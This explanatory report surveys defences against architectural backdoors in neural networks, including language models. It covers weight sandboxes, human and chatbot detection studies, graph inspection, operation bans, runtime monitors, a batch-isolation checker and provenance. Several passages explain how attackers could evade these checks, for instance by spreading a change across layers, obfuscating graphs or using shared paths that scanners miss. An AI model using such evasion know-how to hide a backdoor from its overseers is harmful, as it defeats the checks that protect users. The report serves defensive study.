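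The front layer can disrupt the detector because the exact gates respond only to particular pixel values. After recombination, white may no longer be 1 and black may no longer be 0, so the attacker's trigger stops matching. The back layer makes a targeted attack less predictable because the backdoor may raise the score of a category the attacker didn't intend.

The layer in the example treats each pixel separately, so it can't blur or move a pattern, and a checkerboard usually remains a checkerboard in different shades. The change in shades should defeat a detector that needs exact values, but perhaps not one that looks for strong contrast between neighbouring pixels. A front layer that mixed neighbouring pixels would distort the trigger more, but with a greater risk of reducing accuracy on ordinary inputs.

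Langford and colleagues report that the sandbox worked on the backdoors in their paper, but their descriptions of how well it worked differ. In one passage they write that it "effectively" disrupts the backdoors while preserving accuracy, and in another that it works by "partially disabling" them with a minor loss of performance. The preprint has no results table or success rates for the test, so readers can't tell which of the twelve types the sandbox stopped. The researchers also note that the hidden behaviour is still inside the model and that the sandbox only makes its trigger unknown. An attacker who could query the finished system might be able to find a new trigger, but the researchers report no test of this.

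## How well people, language models and automated checks find these backdoors

A backdoor that survives retraining is still useless to the attacker if someone notices it before the model is used. Langford and colleagues tested whether people and two chatbots could find architectural backdoors by reading code. They proposed several other defences but report testing only the weight sandbox.

### The user study

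The eleven participants came from one university computer science department. In the first part of the study, they looked at pairs of model definitions in a code editor, picked the one they preferred and explained why. They did not yet know that the study was about backdoors. In the second part, the researchers described architectural backdoors, warned that some models might contain one, and gave participants two minutes per model to point out anything suspicious. Each part produced 55 responses.

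| Backdoored model | Clean model it competed with | Times preferred | Times backdoor identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet | 3 of 10 | 0 of 1 |
| ConvNeXt | RegNet | 2 of 5 | 4 of 6 |
| EfficientNetV2 | ShuffleNetV2 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| GoogLeNet | VGG | 0 of 3 | 1 of 8 |
| MobileNetV2 | MNASNet | 0 of 7 | 1 of 4 |
| SwinTransformer | MaxViT | 4 of 5 | 1 of 6 |
| Total | | 12 of 36 | 11 of 30 |

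Participants chose the backdoored model in 33% of the comparisons, below the 50% expected from random choice. But the backdoor's effect can't be separated from that of the architecture, because every pair contained two different architectures rather than a backdoored model and its own clean version. Preferences could be just as lopsided without a backdoor, as when all ten people who compared the clean ViT and MobileNetV3 models chose ViT.

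In their explanations, participants mostly cited simplicity, coding style and familiarity. One objected to a model because it used a common activation function. Participants rarely mentioned the backdoored code, and they quickly dismissed it when they did.

The 37% detection rate comes from the second part. The rows of the paper's table add up to 11 of 30 backdoored models (36.7%), but the table's total line lists 10. Elsewhere the paper reports 10 out of 55, which understates the detection rate because 25 of the 55 definitions had no backdoor.

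Detection rates also varied widely between models. Participants found the backdoor in ConvNeXt or EfficientNetV2 in 8 of 11 attempts, but in the other four models in only 3 of 19, so a different mix of models would have produced a very different average. Only one participant in six identified the backdoor in SwinTransformer, even though the editor displayed a warning on the altered code. Participants had low confidence in about half of their correct answers.

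They also suspected something in 10 of the 25 clean models. The paper's "misidentification rate" of 74% seems to be the share of all suspicions that were about harmless code (29 of 39, using the printed totals). They most often suspected a standard passage that downloads pre-trained weights from a link, followed by one that rescales images using fixed numbers. Langford and colleagues point out that other kinds of attack could exploit both, so these suspicions were reasonable, though wrong.

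False alarms at this rate would make manual review impractical. If one downloaded architecture in a thousand had a backdoor, reviewers who performed like these participants would raise about 400 false alarms per thousand models and have roughly a one-in-three chance of catching the backdoor.

The researchers write that "meaningful statistical inference is impossible" with so few participants and so many architectures, and ask readers to treat these results as anecdotal. Two minutes is also very little time to review a file that may run to thousands of lines, so the results are better evidence of what people find in a quick look than in a security audit.

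### A second study with matched models

Briglia and colleagues repeated the study in 2026 and fixed the problem with the comparisons. Their 14 participants, eleven students and three people from industry, each saw a clean and a backdoored version of the same two models, Qwen3-VL and the image-text matching model BLIP. Participants had 15 minutes to examine the four files and choose between the versions. The researchers then warned them about backdoors and gave them another five minutes to look for suspicious lines.

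Participants chose the backdoored version 18 out of 28 times. Random choices would favour it at least that often about 9% of the time, so this is weak evidence that people preferred the backdoored code and no evidence that the backdoor put them off. Nobody raised a security concern before the warning. Afterwards, one participant found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL and nobody found the one in BLIP.

That is one success in 28 opportunities, far below the rate in the first study, though the two rates aren't directly comparable because the backdoors and models were different. The task was easier than finding a backdoor in practice, in that participants had the right files and a clean copy of each. A program that compares two files line by line would have found the added code immediately, but an ordinary user rarely knows which copy is clean.

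### Language models

On 21 January 2024, Langford and colleagues gave the six backdoored definitions from their study and two clean ones to the free versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard. For each, they asked whether anything in the architecture looked suspicious and whether the chatbot could identify a backdoor. In a third question, they explained what an architectural backdoor is, gave an example and asked for anything similar.

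The paper's abstract states that language models outperform humans at this task, but the results support this only for Bard. Bard identified half of the backdoors when asked each of the first two questions. When asked the third, it identified two and twice refused to answer, so the extra explanation did not help. GPT-3.5 identified none. At best, it mentioned part of one backdoor and suggested that it might be a typing error.

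Bard's lead over the human participants was also small. It found the backdoor in three of six models, and the participants' 37% detection rate would amount to about two of six. Bard also raised false alarms when asked the first question about the clean models, naming five harmless components in ResNet and four in ViT. GPT-3.5 named six in ResNet and nine in ViT.

These results are mainly of historical interest because both chatbots are long out of date. There is no known test of current models on architectural backdoors. The closest evidence comes from a study of ordinary software, *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, by Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026). They tested AI agents on finding backdoors in compiled programs, with a reverse-engineering tool but without the source code. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 49% of the tests.

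It is hard to say what this implies for neural networks. A model definition is much shorter than a 40-megabyte program and is written to be read, which should make a backdoor easier to find. But a backdoor in ordinary software eventually has to do something recognisable, such as accept a secret password, whereas an architectural backdoor consists of the same arithmetic as the rest of the network.

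### Inspecting the computation graph

Langford and colleagues recommend checking the computation graph after the compiler has finished optimising it, because this is the version that will run. A machine-learning framework's summary of a model's layers is not enough, since it doesn't show the logic gates in the paper's own example. The visualisation tool torchviz draws only the components with trainable parameters, so it doesn't show most architectural backdoors either. Netron, another viewer, displays the operations in an exported graph.

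The inspector looks for a branch that leaves the main network and rejoins it later. This can reveal a separate or interleaved path, but not a shared one. Harmless networks can also look backdoored. For example, Langford and colleagues say that part of the graph of YOLOv5, a popular object detector, "looks a lot like a backdoor". An attacker can make inspection harder by using existing tools to obfuscate the graph.

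These backdoors are harder to find in larger models. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* gives the example of Gemma-2B, a small language model with more than 4,000 operations in its graph. Two of the backdoors that Küchler, Shumailov and their co-authors built for it add a total of 19 operations.

A defender can be more selective by checking only the parts of the graph that have access to a semantically meaningful representation, which a trigger detector needs. A typical network has few such parts. The defender first lists every operation that uses the raw input. Most of these should lead straight to the first trainable layer, and any other use needs an explanation. The defender then does the same for the output scores and any frozen pre-trained component, and can ignore everything in between, which is nearly all of a large model.

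This check should catch the backdoor that Briglia and colleagues built, because that backdoor carries the raw numbers representing the prompt's words to a layer deep inside the model. But the check relies on the attacker not knowing the final weights. An attacker who supplies a finished model can study its internal values and place a detector among them, as Küchler and colleagues did. A user who keeps the supplied weights therefore has to check the middle of the graph too. Langford and colleagues report no trial of the method, so nobody has measured how often a person following it would find a backdoor.

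### Banning suspicious operations

A platform could not block these backdoors by refusing models that contain known logic gates, because there are too many gates to list. There are 1,067 exact NAND gates that use four operations, and the number grows exponentially with the number of operations. A random search finds new ones in under a minute. The platform also could not ban the operations that make up the gates, since addition, subtraction and activation functions appear in nearly every network.

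Langford and colleagues suggest banning the structure these gates share, a series of operations with no trainable weights between them. An exact detector can't survive retraining without such a series, so the ban applies whichever gate the attacker chose.

Legitimate designs also chain several weight-free operations. The Mish activation function, for example, multiplies a number *x* by tanh(ln(1 + *e*ˣ)). The researchers propose a list of permitted exceptions, but do not estimate how many ordinary models the rule would reject or how long the list would have to be. They would also ban hypernetworks, which generate the weights of other networks, because a backdoor in one could reprogram the whole model.

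Unexplained constants are also a poor clue, because legitimate architectures contain them too. The definition of MobileNetV3, a compact image classifier, includes a long table of numbers with no stated justification. Langford and colleagues expect such numbers to become more common as automated searches design more architectures. According to Childress and colleagues, fine-grained pruning, which removes parts of the network, can disable simple backdoors that use a single path but doesn't work on distributed ones.

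### Watching the model while it runs

A monitor can check for a backdoor's effect instead of its code. Briglia and colleagues built one for their own attack, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal values when the trigger is present. In a normal run, the values change direction by a fairly typical amount from one layer to the next, and the addition makes that change abnormal. The monitor measures how similar the values are in successive layers and compares the pattern with those learned from clean inputs.

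On Qwen3-VL, it flagged all 500 triggered prompts and 2.6% of clean ones. On BLIP, it flagged 92.4% of triggered inputs and 9.9% of clean ones. The researchers could also work out which word had contributed most to an alarm. For Qwen3-VL, this was the trigger in 499 of 500 cases, so a defender could learn from a single alarm how the attacker was activating the backdoor.

However, the monitor can react only once somebody uses the trigger. The road operator in the original example would learn nothing until the driver arrived with the sticker. Briglia and colleagues tested the monitor only on backdoors that make one large change at a single layer, and they warn that an attacker could spread the change over several layers to make it less noticeable.

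### Proving that users stay separate

Küchler and colleagues presented the Batch Isolation Checker in a paper accepted at the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). It examines an ONNX graph before deployment and tries to prove that no user's request can affect another user's answer in the same batch. They obtained a mathematical guarantee by limiting the check to this one property.

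One automated check labels each user's input with its owner and follows the labels through the model's graph. Every number in the model has a label recording whose data could have influenced it. The model's weights belong to nobody, so they start with a neutral label. Each type of operation has its own rule for labels. Applying an activation function leaves the label unchanged, adding two numbers combines their labels, and rearranging the data rearranges the labels to match. Each user's output must have only that user's label.

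Storing a full list of users for every number would take too much memory, so the checker stores only the lowest and highest user numbers. A value that depends only on user 3 has the label (3, 3). Two labels combine by taking the smaller of the first entries and the larger of the second:

(*a*, *b*) ⋆ (*c*, *d*) = (min(*a*, *c*), max(*b*, *d*))

Combining (3, 3) with (5, 5) gives (3, 5), and the unequal entries show that data from more than one user has mixed. The neutral label, (+∞, −∞), leaves any label it is combined with unchanged. Later operations can only lower the first entry or raise the second, so the entries of a mixed value stay unequal.

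The checker works without information about the trigger because it tracks every route data could take, whether or not a particular input would use it. This can also cause false alarms. For example, if a model added another user's number and then subtracted it, the output would be unaffected but would still be labelled as mixing users' data.

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from the ONNX Community collection on Hugging Face. It proved 361 free of leakage between users and found leakage in 269. The paper's text does not break down the remaining 1,050. Many of these may be models the checker could not analyse, because it needs a rule for every operation in the graph and array sizes that are fixed in advance. Even the most complex models took less than half an hour to check.

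The researchers traced the 269 leaks, which were unintentional, to an operation for dynamic quantization, which stores numbers at lower precision to save memory and time. The operation sets how coarsely it rounds based on the smallest and largest values in the whole batch, so an extreme value in one person's request slightly changes the rounding in everyone else's. The researchers think this would be difficult to exploit.

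Each proof covers one fixed set of input sizes. A backdoor might activate only at a size the proof doesn't cover, so an operator has to check every version that will be used. Each proof also assumes that the compiler and the server work correctly.

More importantly, the guarantee covers only isolation between users, so a model can pass while containing a different architectural backdoor. In the number-plate example, the sticker and the wrong answer both belong to the driver's request, so every value involved has the driver's label and the checker would not flag the backdoor.

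### Provenance and public models

Langford and colleagues consider the best protection to be provenance, a verifiable record of where each part of a model came from. They cite a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who argued that inspecting a program's source code is not enough, because the compiler that translates it could insert a backdoor. Later researchers demonstrated the same attack with compilers for neural networks. The record therefore has to cover the data, weights, architecture and software tools.

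Provenance would have helped the road operator, who could have compared the downloaded definition with the original developer's. It is less useful when several versions exist and none is official, as often happens with neural networks. Provenance also shows only who produced a model, so the user still has to trust that person and the security of their systems.

Companies scan public models for architectural backdoors, but their findings are hard to interpret. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that by April 2025 the company had checked 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. These issues include many other problems, especially files that could run unwanted code, and the company gives no separate count for architectural backdoors.

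Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT ONNX 200*, the scanner's rule for ONNX files, describes an architectural backdoor as "typically a parallel path from model input to model output". This fits the 2023 design, but not a backdoor on a shared path. The rule has flagged models as "Suspicious", including one published under NVIDIA's name (Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC*, scanned in July 2026) and an individual user's upload (Palo Alto Networks' *crowbarmassage / ppo-Pyramids*, scanned in October 2024). Neither listing identifies a trigger or an output that changes when one is present, so the flags are not evidence that anyone tampered with these models. No malicious architectural backdoor on a public hub has been publicly confirmed, but a well-made one could easily have gone unnoticed because the scanners recognise mainly one shape of backdoor.
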